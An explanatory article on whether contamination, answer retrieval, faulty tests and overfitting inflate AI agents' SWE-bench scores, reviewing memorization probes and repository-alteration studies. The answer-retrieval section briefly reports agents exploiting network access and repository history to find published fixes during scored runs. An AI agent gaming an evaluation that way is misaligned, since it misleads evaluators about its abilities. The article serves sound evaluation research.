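# Contamination and benchmark overfitting as explanations for rising AI agent scores

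## How coding agents are scored and what could inflate the scores

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks graded the same way, and AI developers use benchmark scores to compare models. Contamination occurs when a model is exposed to a benchmark's tasks, solutions or tests during training. Benchmark overfitting occurs when tuning a system to a benchmark raises its score but does not improve its performance on similar tasks elsewhere. Sceptics of AI progress cite both, along with faulty tests and answers that agents can access during evaluation, to explain why agents' scores have risen so fast since 2023.

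An agent is a language model that works in a loop with tools, such as a command line, until it finishes a task. Its scaffold is the software around the model that supplies the tools, prompts and limits. Most of the dispute is about agents that write code, and most of that is about a benchmark called SWE-bench (SWE stands for software engineering). The best model solved about 2% of the benchmark's tasks in October 2023, and the best model in July 2026 solved 96% of a cleaned-up subset.

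### How a SWE-bench task works

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) takes its tasks from the history of real open-source projects on GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code. A user who finds a bug or wants a feature opens an "issue" there. A developer with a fix submits a "pull request", a set of proposed code changes, which the project's maintainers merge if they approve. The researchers collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's test files. They then ran the tests before and after each fix and kept only the cases in which at least one test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks.

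In each task, the pull request's changes to ordinary code become the gold patch, the human-written fix used as the reference solution, and its changes to test files become the hidden tests, which the agent does not see. In one task from SymPy, a Python library for algebra, the issue describes a crash when the function kernS receives the input (2*x)/(x-1). The hidden test calls kernS with that input and checks that it returns the right expression.

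A run goes like this:

1. The evaluator resets the repository, meaning the project's whole collection of code, to its state just before the human fix. The repositories average 438,000 lines, not counting tests.
2. The agent receives that repository and the text of the issue, about 195 words on average.
3. The agent searches the code, edits it and submits a patch, a file listing the lines to add and remove.
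4. The grading software takes a clean copy of the old repository, installs it, adds the hidden tests and applies the agent's patch.
5. The software runs two groups of tests. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass once the gold patch is in, so they check whether the agent fixed the issue. Pass-to-pass tests already passed before the fix, so they check whether the agent broke something that used to work.
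6. The task counts as resolved if every test in both groups passes. A missing test counts as a failure, and a patch that the software cannot apply scores zero.

The score is the percentage of tasks resolved. Nobody compares the agent's patch with the gold patch, so a quite different fix can pass. A nearly correct fix gets no partial credit. For example, on a task from Sphinx, a documentation tool, one of the models in the 2023 study edited the right function but made it behave as if a certain setting were always on, so the patch failed a test with the setting off.

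The models in that study received the issue and a selection of files in one prompt and had to write the patch directly, so they were not yet acting as agents. Anthropic's Claude 2 did best, at 1.96%.

### The rise of the scores

Some of the original tasks were unfair. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. The issue describes a function that ignores one of its arguments, but the hidden test passes only if the code gives a deprecation warning with the exact wording the developers chose in a discussion the agent cannot read. Working with the benchmark's creators, OpenAI had 93 software developers screen 1,699 tasks and published 500 that passed as SWE-bench Verified. With the same scaffold, OpenAI's own model GPT-4o scored 16% on the original set and 33.2% on the new one. Part of the increase came from a shift toward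 easier tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as expected if the screen had removed tasks that nobody could pass.

SWE-Bench Pro followed in 2025. According to Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 (a report that accompanies a model's release), the benchmark is a harder variant whose problems come from actively maintained repositories, need larger changes across several files and have fewer publicly available answers.

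Companies came to quote their SWE-bench Verified scores at each release. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025), a June 2025 review for Epoch AI, lists Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 62.3%, or 70.2% with a custom scaffold. The best published score then rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before February 2026, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the post in which the company stopped reporting the benchmark. OpenAI interpreted this as a slowdown. Scores then rose by about 15 points in five months.

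Anthropic's Opus models allow a comparison over that stretch because they have two sets of figures, Anthropic's own and those from Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* leaderboard. Vals AI runs nearly every model on the same bare scaffold, mini-SWE-agent, with a command line as the only tool. Anthropic's figures and dates below come from There's AI For That's *SWE-bench Verified*, a site that collects published results, except for the last two rows, which come from R&D World (2026) and Anthropic's system card.

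| Model | Date | Developer's figure | Vals AI's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 80.9% | 76.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 80.8% | 78.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | 87.6% | 82.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | by June 2026 | 88.6% | 88.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 96.0% | 97.0% |

From the first row to the last, the developer's figures rise by 15 points and Vals AI's by almost 21, so the size of the gain depends on who ran the test, even before considering leaked answers. Scaffolds are one reason. OpenAI noted in 2024 that GPT-4 scored anywhere from 2.7% to 28.3% on SWE-bench Lite, an easier 300-task subset, depending on the scaffold. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* reports a gap of 25% for GPT-5 between OpenAI's own coding tool, Codex, and a plain command-line scaffold, but only 4% for GPT-5.4. A single scaffold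 can also change over time, and SWE-bench's maintainers warn that results from versions 1 and 2 of mini-SWE-agent are not necessarily comparable.

The set of tasks varies too. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, which documents the organization's own runs, notes that OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477 of the 500 tasks and Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489, because some tasks would not run reliably. Epoch AI uses 484. In February 2026, a major upgrade of its scaffold, environments and token limits raised scores significantly with no change to the models. A rise in the headline figure therefore combines better models with better software around them. None of this is inflation in the sceptics' sense, since an agent with a better scaffold does fix more bugs.

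The gains since 2025 were largest on the longer tasks. On Vals AI's scaffold, GPT-5 solved 84% of the tasks that annotators expected to take a human under 15 minutes and 26% of those expected to take one to four hours. Claude Opus 5 solved 98% and 90%. The easy tasks had little room for improvement, which explains part of the difference, and the longer group has only 42 tasks. By September 2026 the three best models were within 0.8 points of one another, or four tasks out of 500. Vals AI had stopped running the benchmark on new models because of saturation, meaning that the best systems score too near the maximum for the benchmark to separate them.

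### The sceptical argument

The case against reading these figures as progress runs roughly as follows:

1. A score is evidence of skill only if passing the tests takes the skill.
2. The tasks, the human fixes and the tests are public, and developers train their models on public code.
3. The tests are imperfect judges, and they accept some wrong solutions.
4. Companies advertise the score, so they have reason to tune their systems to it.
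5. Scores can therefore rise without a matching rise in skill, and the recorded rise is weak evidence of progress.

Landgrebe and Smith (2026) make the broadest version of this argument in *Why machines will still not rule the world*. They hold that artificial general intelligence is mathematically impossible and treat rising benchmark scores as the main empirical objection to that view. They reply that contamination, flawed tests and strategic optimization have compromised the benchmarks, citing Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target.

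OpenAI, which does not dispute that AI is progressing, wrote in a February 2026 post that improvements on SWE-bench Verified no longer reflected meaningful improvements in real-world software development. It said they increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark in training.

Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues (2026) at JetBrains Research, the research arm of a company that makes programming tools, make a more cautious argument in *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability*. They say a higher Verified score might reflect skill that transfers to other coding work, skill limited to this family of tasks, accidental tuning to the benchmark's format or scaffold, contamination, or a mixture, and that there is no standard way to tell which. They mainly criticize academic projects that train a model further on SWE-bench-style tasks and then report few results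 on other kinds of tasks. They find the evidence of real gains stronger for large commercial models, because developers report improvements on many benchmarks, including some unrelated to code.

Premise 2 is hard to dispute. Brand and Denain point out that half of the issues in SWE-bench Verified date from 2020 or earlier, and nearly half come from a single project, the web framework Django. When OpenAI launched the benchmark, it warned that training data drawn from the internet probably included the tasks.

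The last step of the argument is the weakest, because premises 2 to 4 show that scores *can* rise without skill, but not that they did. Landgrebe and Smith partly concede this, noting that a test that overstates a capability does not show the capability to be absent. As numerical evidence, they cite the gap between benchmarks. Leading models scored roughly 23% on SWE-Bench Pro at its release, while comparable models scored above 70% on Verified. Landgrebe and Smith allow that Pro's harder tasks explain some of that gap. The gap has also narrowed considerably since, with R&D World listing Claude Fable 5 at 95.0% on Verified and 80.0% on Pro in June 2026.

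Most of the human fixes were already on GitHub when OpenAI trained GPT-4o, yet GPT-4o solved only a third of Verified. Exposure alone therefore cannot explain why a later model solves 96%. For contamination to explain the rise, its effect must have grown. Later models may retain more of what they read, and copies of the benchmark, with discussion and worked solutions, may have spread online after 2023. Both are plausible, but they are claims about change over time and need their own evidence.

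### Four explanations for an inflated score

Sceptics often run contamination together with the other explanations under the word "cheating", but they work differently and call for different checks.

**Contamination** happens before the test, when a model is exposed to the test's tasks in training. It matters most when it leads to memorization, meaning that the model stores specific training content and can reproduce or use it later. A model may have seen a task without retaining anything useful, so exposure gives only an upper limit on the problem. Jimenez and colleagues ran the earliest check on SWE-bench in 2023, comparing tasks from before and after the start of that year. Claude 2 solved 4.87% of the older tasks and 4.23% of the newer ones. ChatGPT-3.5 did slightly better on the newer ones. GPT-4, which they ran on only a quarter of the tasks, solved 1.96% of the older ones and none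 of the newer ones. They took the result as largely reassuring, but scores that low left little inflation to find, and the comparison does not apply to models trained since.

**Answer retrieval** occurs when an agent finds the published or leftover solution during the test. The standard set-up copies a mirror of the project with its history, then resets the files to the moment before the fix. The later history, including the human fix, can stay in the copy. That was harmless in 2023, when models only wrote patches from a prompt, but an agent with a command line can read it. Epoch AI therefore deletes all history after the date of the issue and cuts off network access. The Center for AI Safety describes agents that exploited the network and the project history in an appendix to its SWE-Bench Pro evaluation.

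**Faulty tests** can accept a wrong or incomplete solution (a false pass) or reject a correct one (a false fail). False passes can occur because the benchmark runs only the tests in files that the original pull request touched, so damage elsewhere in the project goes unnoticed. The scikit-learn task is likely to produce false fails because a model that hasn't seen the pull request has almost no chance of guessing the exact warning message. Contamination can then raise scores, since a model that remembers the pull request can supply the wording. OpenAI found evidence in 2026 that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen in training, because they had information that the task descriptions left out.

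**Benchmark overfitting** can occur without leaked answers or faulty tests. A developer may train a model on thousands of transcripts of agents fixing Python issues, or adjust a scaffold until it suits the benchmark's 500 tasks. The resulting agent may solve those tasks correctly and unaided, but its score is misleading as a measure of general programming ability if it does no better than its predecessor on other kinds of coding work or unfamiliar projects.

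### What a pass rate is made of

A sum makes the relation between these explanations clearer. Let P be the observed pass rate. Then

P = S + M + R + F

where each letter is a share of all the tasks. S is the share on which the agent worked out a correct solution and the tests accepted it. M is the share it passed with an answer it recalled from training, and R the share it passed with an answer it retrieved during the run. F covers the other false passes, the wrong or incomplete solutions that got through without either kind of help.

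False fails do not appear in the sum because they never reach the score, but they lower it. If N is the share of tasks on which the agent worked out a correct solution and the tests rejected it, then the share it really solved is T = S + N. Inflation, the amount by which the score overstates that share, is

P − T = M + R + F − N

Suppose an agent correctly solves 60 of 100 tasks, but the tests reject 6 of those solutions. It also passes 7 other tasks from memory, 2 by retrieving the answer and 5 with incorrect patches. Its score is 54 + 7 + 2 + 5 = 68, which overstates its work by 8 points. If stricter tests rejected 20 of the 60 correct solutions, the score would fall to 54 and understate its work by 6 points. OpenAI said in 2024 that the original SWE-bench also understated agents' abilities.

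An agent that recalls a fix might have found it anyway. Annotators estimated that about 39% of the tasks in Verified would each take an experienced engineer under 15 minutes, and Brand and Denain found that the human fixes for these tasks change five lines on average. A model that can recall a fix this short can often write one without recalling it. Subtracting every recalled answer from the score therefore gives a lower bound on what the agent could do without its memory, and the true figure may be well above it.

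Overfitting has no separate letter because an overfitted agent's solutions are correct, so the tests rightly accept them and they count under S. Auditing the answers or the tests can't expose overfitting, so the only way to detect it is to run the agent on similar tasks from another source.

### The level of a score and the gain between two models

The dispute over progress is about gains between models, and inflated scores overstate a gain only if the newer model's score is inflated by more than the older one's. Suppose model A scores 50 and its successor, model B, scores 70. If both scores are inflated by 10 points, the true scores are 40 and 60, and the 20-point gain is real. If A's score is inflated by 10 points and B's by 25, the true scores are 40 and 45, and only 5 points of the gain are real.

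In general, the observed gain equals the real gain plus the change in inflation, which can be negative. If evaluators block access to the project history after testing A, B's score might be less inflated than A's, and the published figures would then understate the improvement. If contamination accounts for a fifth of each model's passes, it adds more points to the higher score. A and B would then really solve 40 and 56, and the real gain would be 16.

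On Vals AI's scaffold, GPT-5 resolved 69.0% of Verified and Claude Opus 5 resolved 97.0%, a difference of 140 tasks. To explain the whole difference, inflation would have to add 140 more tasks to Claude Opus 5's score than to GPT-5's. A memory probe or test audit that covers only one of the two models cannot show whether it did.

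## What models remember of benchmark tasks

A model that has memorized a benchmark's fixes should be able to reproduce some of them without seeing the code. Several research groups have tested this by withholding the repository and asking a model for the file, function or patch that resolved an issue. Their results are only indirect evidence about M, the share of tasks that an agent passes with a recalled answer, because a model may be able to recite information that it does not use when it works on a task.

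### OpenAI's probe

OpenAI ran the best-known of these probes for the February 2026 post in which it dropped SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5 questioned three other models, GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, about each task in the benchmark:

1. GPT-5 received the task's identifier, its description, the gold patch and the hidden tests.
2. It had 15 turns to draw details of the task out of the target model. It could vary its questions, the target's standing instructions and the "prefill", a few opening words that the target has to continue as though it had written them.
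3. After each turn, a judge model graded how much new task-specific information had appeared, from "none" to "strong", and GPT-5 adjusted its approach.
4. Where the grade was "strong", another judge checked that GPT-5 had not given the answer away. OpenAI's staff then read the strong examples that they published.

All three models reproduced a gold patch, or word-for-word details of a problem statement, for at least some tasks. OpenAI did not publish the number of tasks.

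Of the published examples, Gemini's is the most convincing because it includes the line numbers of a code change, which programming skill does not help a model guess. The task, django-11099, concerns a username check in Django that accepted names ending in a line break. Given only the task's identifier, Gemini returned details of the description, the corrected text pattern and the line numbers.

GPT-5.2 reproduced the gold patch for django-11451 less exactly than OpenAI described. The fix stops Django from querying its database when a login attempt lacks a username or a password. GPT-5 gave GPT-5.2 the task's identifier and a fragment of the issue's title, which mentioned only the username. GPT-5.2 named the right file and method and wrote the gold patch's condition, including the part about the password, but put the check in the wrong place. The gold patch looks for the username in whatever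 field the site uses for logins before checking whether it is missing. GPT-5.2's version checks first, so it would reject a login that supplies an email address in a separate email field.

The fix for astropy-13236, a task from the astronomy library Astropy, deletes a few lines that automatically converted one kind of array. When asked about the task, Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and the method and quoted the deleted lines, a comment and the four lines of code beneath it. Those lines were in Astropy's public code before the fix, and any agent that opens the file will see them. The prompt had already described the issue as being about stopping the conversion. The example therefore shows that Claude had memorized some of Astropy's source code, but not whether it had memorized the fix.

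OpenAI ran the same probe on SWE-Bench Pro and found fewer and weaker cases. No model produced a complete gold patch word for word.

### A parameter that the task never named

OpenAI began to suspect contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks it had identified as almost impossible. The example it published is django-14725. The hidden tests for this task require a new parameter called edit_only, which stops a set of forms from creating new records. The task description does not explicitly ask for a parameter of that name, so a correct solution can fail, as on the scikit-learn task with the exact warning. In its reasoning on the task, GPT-5.2 noted that edit_only was "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2". Django 4.1 did add the parameter, and OpenAI concluded that the model knew the release notes.

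This is better evidence than the probe transcripts because it comes from an attempt at the task. However, GPT-5.2 recalled only one name from public documentation, which a working Django developer might also know, and it still had to write the feature. The recall becomes a problem when the score is used to compare models, because a model trained on the release notes passes while another that can build the feature equally well fails.

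The 31 tasks make up 6.2% of the benchmark, about as much as the best score had risen in the preceding six months. Memory could account for that entire rise if the earlier leading model had solved none of them, but memory of this kind would account for almost none of it if that model had solved nearly as many. OpenAI did not report how many of them an earlier model solved. It also did not say how many of the 31 it had traced to recall, and the model may have solved some without recall, since a model can sometimes guess the name that a test demands.

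### Naming the file from the issue alone

A simpler test is to ask which file needs the fix, which is easy to do for hundreds of tasks from different sources and so allows comparison between them. *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam, 2025) gave ten OpenAI and Anthropic models the text of an issue and the name of the project, with no list of files, and asked for one file path. An answer counted as right if it exactly matched a file that the gold patch changes. The best model, OpenAI's o3, was right on 76% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks.

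To see how much of that was memory, Liang and colleagues asked the same question about 245 tasks from seven other popular projects, including NumPy and pandas. They report a highest accuracy of 53%, although their chart shows 55% for o3 and 56% for Claude Opus 4. In Verified, 27% of the issues mention the right path, which gives the answer away. Without such issues, o3 still scored higher on Verified (70%) than on the other projects (47%).

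The models' advantage on Verified seems to come from the older tasks themselves rather than from familiarity with the projects. A model that has learned how a well-known project such as Django is organized will find the right file more often, as an experienced contributor would. That knowledge is useful on real work and does not make a score dishonest. Liang and colleagues also collected 217 more recent issues from the projects that SWE-bench uses, which help to test whether this knowledge explains the advantage. If it were the main cause, the models should have kept most of their advantage on these issues. Across the ten models in the chart, accuracy averages 67% on Verified, 50% on the recent issues and 50% on the other projects.

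The comparison is imperfect because recent issues may concern files that did not exist when the models were trained, and older code has had more years of public discussion. The clearer issue texts in SWE-bench Verified explain little of the gap, because accuracy was only three or four points lower on SWE-bench tasks outside that subset.

Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan (2025), in *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?*, ran a similar test with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet and found a larger contrast. Given only the issue text, Claude 3.5 Sonnet named every file that the fix changed on 65% of the Verified tasks. It did so on 12% of 500 issues from BeetleBox, a collection of bugs from other projects, and on 12% of the September 2025 tasks of SWE-rebench, a benchmark whose maintainers keep adding recent issues.

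Much of that contrast probably comes from the size of the fixes. On Verified, the same model named at least one right file on 73% of tasks and every right file on 65%, as one would expect if most fixes change a single file. On BeetleBox the figures were 43% and 12%, so the fixes there must often change several files. It is fairer to compare the shares of tasks with at least one right file, 73% against 43%, and that gap is about the size that Liang and colleagues found.

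Prathifkumar and colleagues also repeated the test with a list of the project's files in the prompt. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then named at least one correct file on 84% of the Verified tasks, 69% of the BeetleBox issues and 87% of the SWE-rebench tasks from January 2025. It did slightly better on the SWE-rebench tasks than on the Verified tasks, although the paper describes the Verified results as always significantly better. An agent in a scored run can list and search the files, so remembering a bug's location helps much less there than in the test.

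### Reproducing the fix

Liang and colleagues also tested whether the model remembered the fix. They removed the functions that each gold patch changes and asked the model to write them back, given the issue, the functions' names and the rest of the file. They measured the share of five-token sequences in the model's answer that also occur in the real function (a token is a word or a fragment of code).

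| Model | SWE-bench Verified | Recent issues, same projects | Other popular projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 15.0% | 9.8% | 7.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 18.5% | 11.1% | 9.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 27.6% | 16.5% | 11.7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 34.9% | 18.2% | 13.9% |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 13.9% | 8.0% | 7.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 8.3% | 6.1% | 6.0% |

Signs of memorization grew from one Claude model to the next, as the gap between scores on Verified and on recent issues from the same projects widened from about 5 points to about 17. From GPT-4o to GPT-4.1, the gap shrank from about 6 points to 2.

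Most of a repaired function is code that was there before the repair, so an answer can overlap with it even if the model doesn't remember the fix. Liang and colleagues therefore also compared each answer with the buggy version of the function. On Verified, the Claude models' answers were closer to the fixed version than to the buggy one by 2.7 to 6.2 points, and those of OpenAI's models generally by less than 2 points. On the recent issues, most models' answers were closer to the buggy version. This suggests that the models had stored faint traces of the older fixes.

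Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, had people do the questioning. Human experts split each Verified issue into small pieces of meaning, ordered from vague to specific, and revealed them round by round. The model began with the task's identifier and a few pieces of the issue, and it never saw the repository, the gold patch or the tests. After each round, the experts compared its answer with the reference material, looked for correct details that the prompt had not supplied, and sorted what they found into four grades:

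- no valid recall;
- recall of the affected files or symbols (the names of functions, classes and variables);
- recall of the logic of the repair;
- recall of the patch or the tests, such as the changed lines themselves.

For every model they evaluated, the experts found clear evidence of leakage on more than 65% of the tasks, and recall of the patch or the tests on more than 18%.

The larger figure includes tasks on which a model named only the right file or function. Chen and colleagues do not report asking the same questions about tasks written after the models' training, so we can't tell how many of those answers the models inferred rather than remembered. The ten models that Liang and colleagues tested named the right file for about half of the recent issues, many of which they could hardly have memorized. Inference is a less likely explanation for the 18%, although a reader of the issue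 can sometimes write a one-line fix exactly as its original programmer did.

In *Cross-Context Verification*, Song (2026) tested for memory by checking how consistent a model's answers were. Song reasoned that a memorized fix should be the same every time, while a fix the model works out should vary between attempts. Song gave Claude Opus 4.6 the issue text of nine Verified tasks, including all three of OpenAI's published examples, without the repository and in five separate sessions per task. On django-11451, the model returned the gold patch all five times, in about five seconds and with no visible reasoning. On django-11099, it returned five identical patches that nearly matched the gold patch. On astropy-13236, the task on which Claude Opus 4.5 had quoted the old code, it reasoned at length and produced five different solutions.

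Song took the Astropy result as a sign that the earlier contamination label was wrong for this newer model. The Django results may not come from memory, because both fixes are tiny. The issue behind django-11099 even proposes a corrected pattern, so a model could give the same short answer every time without having memorized it. On astropy-7606, the model produced nearly the same patch in all five sessions. The patch differed from the human fix and failed when Song tested it, so if this was recall, the model had memorized a wrong answer. The method is promising, but nine tasks and one model are too few for a reliable measurement.

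### What a skilled guesser would get right

Code is repetitive, so models can often predict code they have never seen. Ramos, Canelas and colleagues (2024) measured this in *Are Large Language Models Memorizing Bug Benchmarks?* by giving openly available models the beginning of a file, asking for the next five tokens and counting exact matches. On projects from 2024, which the models had probably never seen, the matches averaged 47% for Java and 48% for Python. An older model, codegen-multi, reached 82% on Defects4J, a widely used collection of Java bugs. Only the part of a match rate above roughly half is therefore a sign of memory.

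One of the tests by Liang and colleagues lacks such a comparison. They gave each model the lines just before a changed passage and counted the tasks on which it exactly reproduced at least one changed passage. The share rose with each generation of Claude, from 12.1% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 31.6% for Claude Opus 4, while three OpenAI chat models stayed between 17% and 19%. They ran this test only on Verified, where the passages can be very short. *BenchChecker* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) shows an Astropy fix that replaces the number 1 with the variable name "right". A good programmer has a fair chance of writing that line unaided, and the chance is higher for a better model, so some of the rise across the Claude models may be due to skill.

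Wu and colleagues argue that matching a model's patch against the human one cannot settle the question in either direction. A model can infer the same patch from the issue, and it can also remember the idea of a fix and write it differently. Their method has two stages. The first tests whether a model was trained on a project at all:

1. They find snippets of code that recur within the project, since models memorize repeated text more readily.
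2. In each snippet they pick a target word that is rare in other projects and hard to predict from the text before it.
3. They give the model the text up to that word and record a hit if any of its many attempted continuations contains the word.
4. They calculate how likely it is that guessing alone would produce so many hits.

If a model that never saw the project would hit with probability P₀, the chance of its getting k or more hits in n attempts is

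p = Σ C(n, i) · P₀^i · (1 − P₀)^(n − i), summed over i from k to n,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i attempts out of n. Suppose that P₀ is 0.1, a value that Wu and colleagues suggest when nobody can measure it, and that the model hits 7 times in 20 attempts. A guesser would expect 2 hits and would get 7 or more about once in 400 tries, so the model has very probably seen the project.

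In the second stage, Wu and colleagues check, without using the model, whether the benchmark's fix was still in the project's code at the model's training cutoff. If so, they count the task as contaminated. They tested the method on three models whose training data is public, measuring the probability that it ranks a contaminated task above a clean one. Random guessing would give 0.5. The method scored above 0.9 on Verified, while older detection methods, which rely on the probability a model assigns to a text, stayed close to 0.5.

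Wu and colleagues measured exposure and found 78.9% of the Verified patches in The Stack v2, a large public collection of code for training models. Chen and colleagues found that models recalled the patch or the tests on more than 18% of tasks. The two studies used different models, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that models see far more fixes than they can repeat.

### From memory to a passing score

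Recall under questioning matters little unless agents use it in scored runs and it helps them pass. Chen and colleagues' figures show that models can fail tasks they appear to remember. GPT-5.1 showed signs of leakage on more than 65% of the Verified tasks but solved 44.6% of all Verified tasks under ordinary conditions, so it failed at least a fifth of the benchmark despite some apparent memory of those tasks. Their main experiment tries to disrupt memory by renaming and rearranging the repository.

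Wu and colleagues estimated the effect on scores by removing the tasks their method flagged. For the ten best entries on the Verified leaderboard, the pass rate on tasks that take a human one to four hours fell by more than 20% of its original value. The loss shrank over time, from 40% for systems of 2023 to 5% for systems of 2025. If inflation did fall that steeply, the published scores understate how much the systems improved. However, the estimate rests on few tasks. Verified has only 42 of that length, and roughly nine are left if the method flags about four fifths of them, as the figure for The Stack v2 suggests. Those nine would also be unusual, because their fixes did not survive in the later code.

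Researchers can also look for memorized code in what agents submit. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark that includes restructuring existing code and writing tests, compares each passing solution with the gold patch. The similarity was low enough to rule out word-for-word copying, even though the original changes are public. The comparison would miss an agent that remembered the idea of a change and wrote its own version.

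*E2E-SWE* (Ding, Bi and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, did find memorized code in scored runs. Agents had to build 186 complete programs, each modelled on a public project, from written specifications, starting from an empty folder and without internet access. Ding and colleagues measured what share of the 12-token sequences in an agent's code also occurs in the original, and counted the tasks on which that share exceeded half. Claude Opus 4.6 had no such tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 had 24, Claude Opus 5 had 25 and Claude Fable 5 had 30. On one task, Fable 5's code overlapped with the original by 98%. GPT-5.6 Sol's overlap never exceeded 14.35%.

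Memorization in the Claude models thus grew sharply within a few releases, as the sceptical argument requires, and pass rates rose too, from 22.6% for Opus 4.6 to 67.7% for Opus 5. But the memorized code seems to have helped little. On the tasks with heavy overlap, Fable 5's pass rate was 0.6 points lower than on the rest, Opus 4.8's was 5.3 points higher and Opus 5's was 9.6 points higher. For Opus 5, an advantage of 9.6 points on 25 of 186 tasks adds about 1.3 points to the overall score, out of a gain of 45. Memory could have contributed more, because the remembered projects may have been harder ones that Opus 5 would otherwise have failed. If it would have failed all 25 without its memory, memory would account for about 10 of the 45 points. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 61.2% of the tasks with no heavy overlap on any of them.

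Differences between these tasks and those in SWE-bench limit the comparison. The original projects have a median of about 7,400 lines, the tests are new, and one mistake anywhere fails the task, so a model that remembers half of a program must still write the rest correctly. A typical SWE-bench fix is a few lines long, so a model that remembers it has the whole answer.

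## Scores after memory is disrupted or screened out

Memory probes don't measure how many points a model's memory adds to its score. Researchers have tried to measure this in two ways. One is to change the tasks so that remembered answers no longer fit, rerun the agents, and see how far the scores fall. The other is to keep the tasks unchanged, search the agents' patches for signs of copying from memory, and recompute the scores without the suspect tasks.

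### Altering the repositories

Chen and colleagues, who had questioned models about the Verified tasks, also built a system for altering those tasks. SchrodingerRepo shows the agent a disguised version of the repository that still contains the bug. It combines four alterations, which the researchers can also apply one at a time:

1. **Reworded issue.** A language model paraphrases and reorders the issue and drops details that do not affect the task. A second model checks that nothing essential has gone missing, and an engineer reviews the result.
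2. **Renamed files and symbols.** A translation layer between the agent and the repository replaces the project's own names for files, functions and classes. Django's QuerySet might become LedgerSuite, and every other name containing "Query" then gets "Ledger" as well. Names from Python itself and from outside libraries stay the same. The files on disk do not change, because the layer translates the agent's commands back before they run.
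3. **Reordered code.** The software shuffles the functions, classes and methods within a file, after working out which definitions must come before others for the file to load.
4. **Rewritten code.** A coding agent rewrites the code around the bug in a different form that behaves the same way, bug included.

To save computing costs, the researchers reordered and rewrote only code connected with the gold patch.

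The experiment depends on the alterations leaving the bug unchanged. After reordering or rewriting the code, Chen and colleagues ran the project's tests and kept the new version only if every pass-to-pass test still passed and the fail-to-pass tests still failed. Reviewers also compared 100 randomly chosen tasks per alteration with the originals. When the agent finished, the software computed the difference between the agent's final code and the original repository so that the ordinary hidden tests could grade it. A random seed determines each altered version, and the researchers averaged the results over three versions per task.

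The study tested four models on mini-SWE-agent, with its default settings and a limit of 250 actions per task. It tested Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite on only the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage.

| Model | Original repositories | Renaming only | All four alterations | Actions per task, original and altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 40.4% | 35.6% | 11 and 20 |
| GPT 5.1 | 44.6% | 37.2% | 36.2% | 20 and 33 |
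| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 66.8% | 46 and 100 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite (300 tasks) | 56.7% | not tested | 42.3% | 51 and 92 |

Scores fell by 6.0 to 14.4 points, which is 8% of the original score for DeepSeek-v4-Flash, 19% for GPT 5.1, 24% for GPT-5.4-mini and 25% for Gemini. Gemini's drop is hard to interpret because there is no matching result for the 200 tasks with weaker signs of leakage. If memory caused the drop, it should be much smaller on those tasks.

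Renaming caused most of the drop in scores. Rewording the issue did not change either GPT model's score and lowered DeepSeek's by 2.0 points, while reordering lowered the three models' scores by 0.8 to 3.4 points. Rewriting the code around the bug lowered scores by 1.2 to 2.8 points. That is surprisingly little if agents pass by reciting patches, because a patch memorized word for word will not fit code that no longer contains those words. These figures suggest that the models passed few tasks by recitation, but they do not capture all of M, because an agent that remembers the idea of a fix can still adapt it.

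Renaming removes a different kind of knowledge, that of where things are in a project. Chen and colleagues describe an agent's two runs on django-11999, an issue about Django overwriting a display method that the user has defined. In the original repository, the agent went straight to the folder where Django keeps its database models, searched for the method's name and found the faulty line. The run took 37 actions. In the altered repository, the folder was called storage_engine/object_models and the method followed the pattern render_%s_label. The agent had to explore the whole project first, and it took 217 actions to produce the same patch.

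Across the benchmark, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek used more than 80% of their extra actions to move around the project, search, read and run small experiments, and the rest to edit and test. DeepSeek explored much more than GPT-5.4-mini and lost less of its score. Some of the extra failures may also come from the 250-action limit, which an agent is more likely to reach when it has to explore.

### Lost memory or added difficulty

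A lower score on altered tasks suggests memorization only if the alterations do not make the tasks harder in themselves, and there is some reason to think they do. LedgerSuite is a less descriptive name than QuerySet for a class that handles sets of database queries, so even a programmer who had never heard of Django would probably find the renamed code harder to follow.

Chen and colleagues tested this on 110 tasks from the March 2026 edition of SWE-rebench, all created after the release of GPT-5.4-mini. The model cannot have memorized those fixes. It solved 17.27% of the tasks, or 19 of them, in the original repositories and 17.27% in the altered ones. If the alterations add the same difficulty to old and new tasks, the part of the fall on Verified that comes from familiarity is

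(46.8 − 35.6) − (17.27 − 17.27) = 11.2 points

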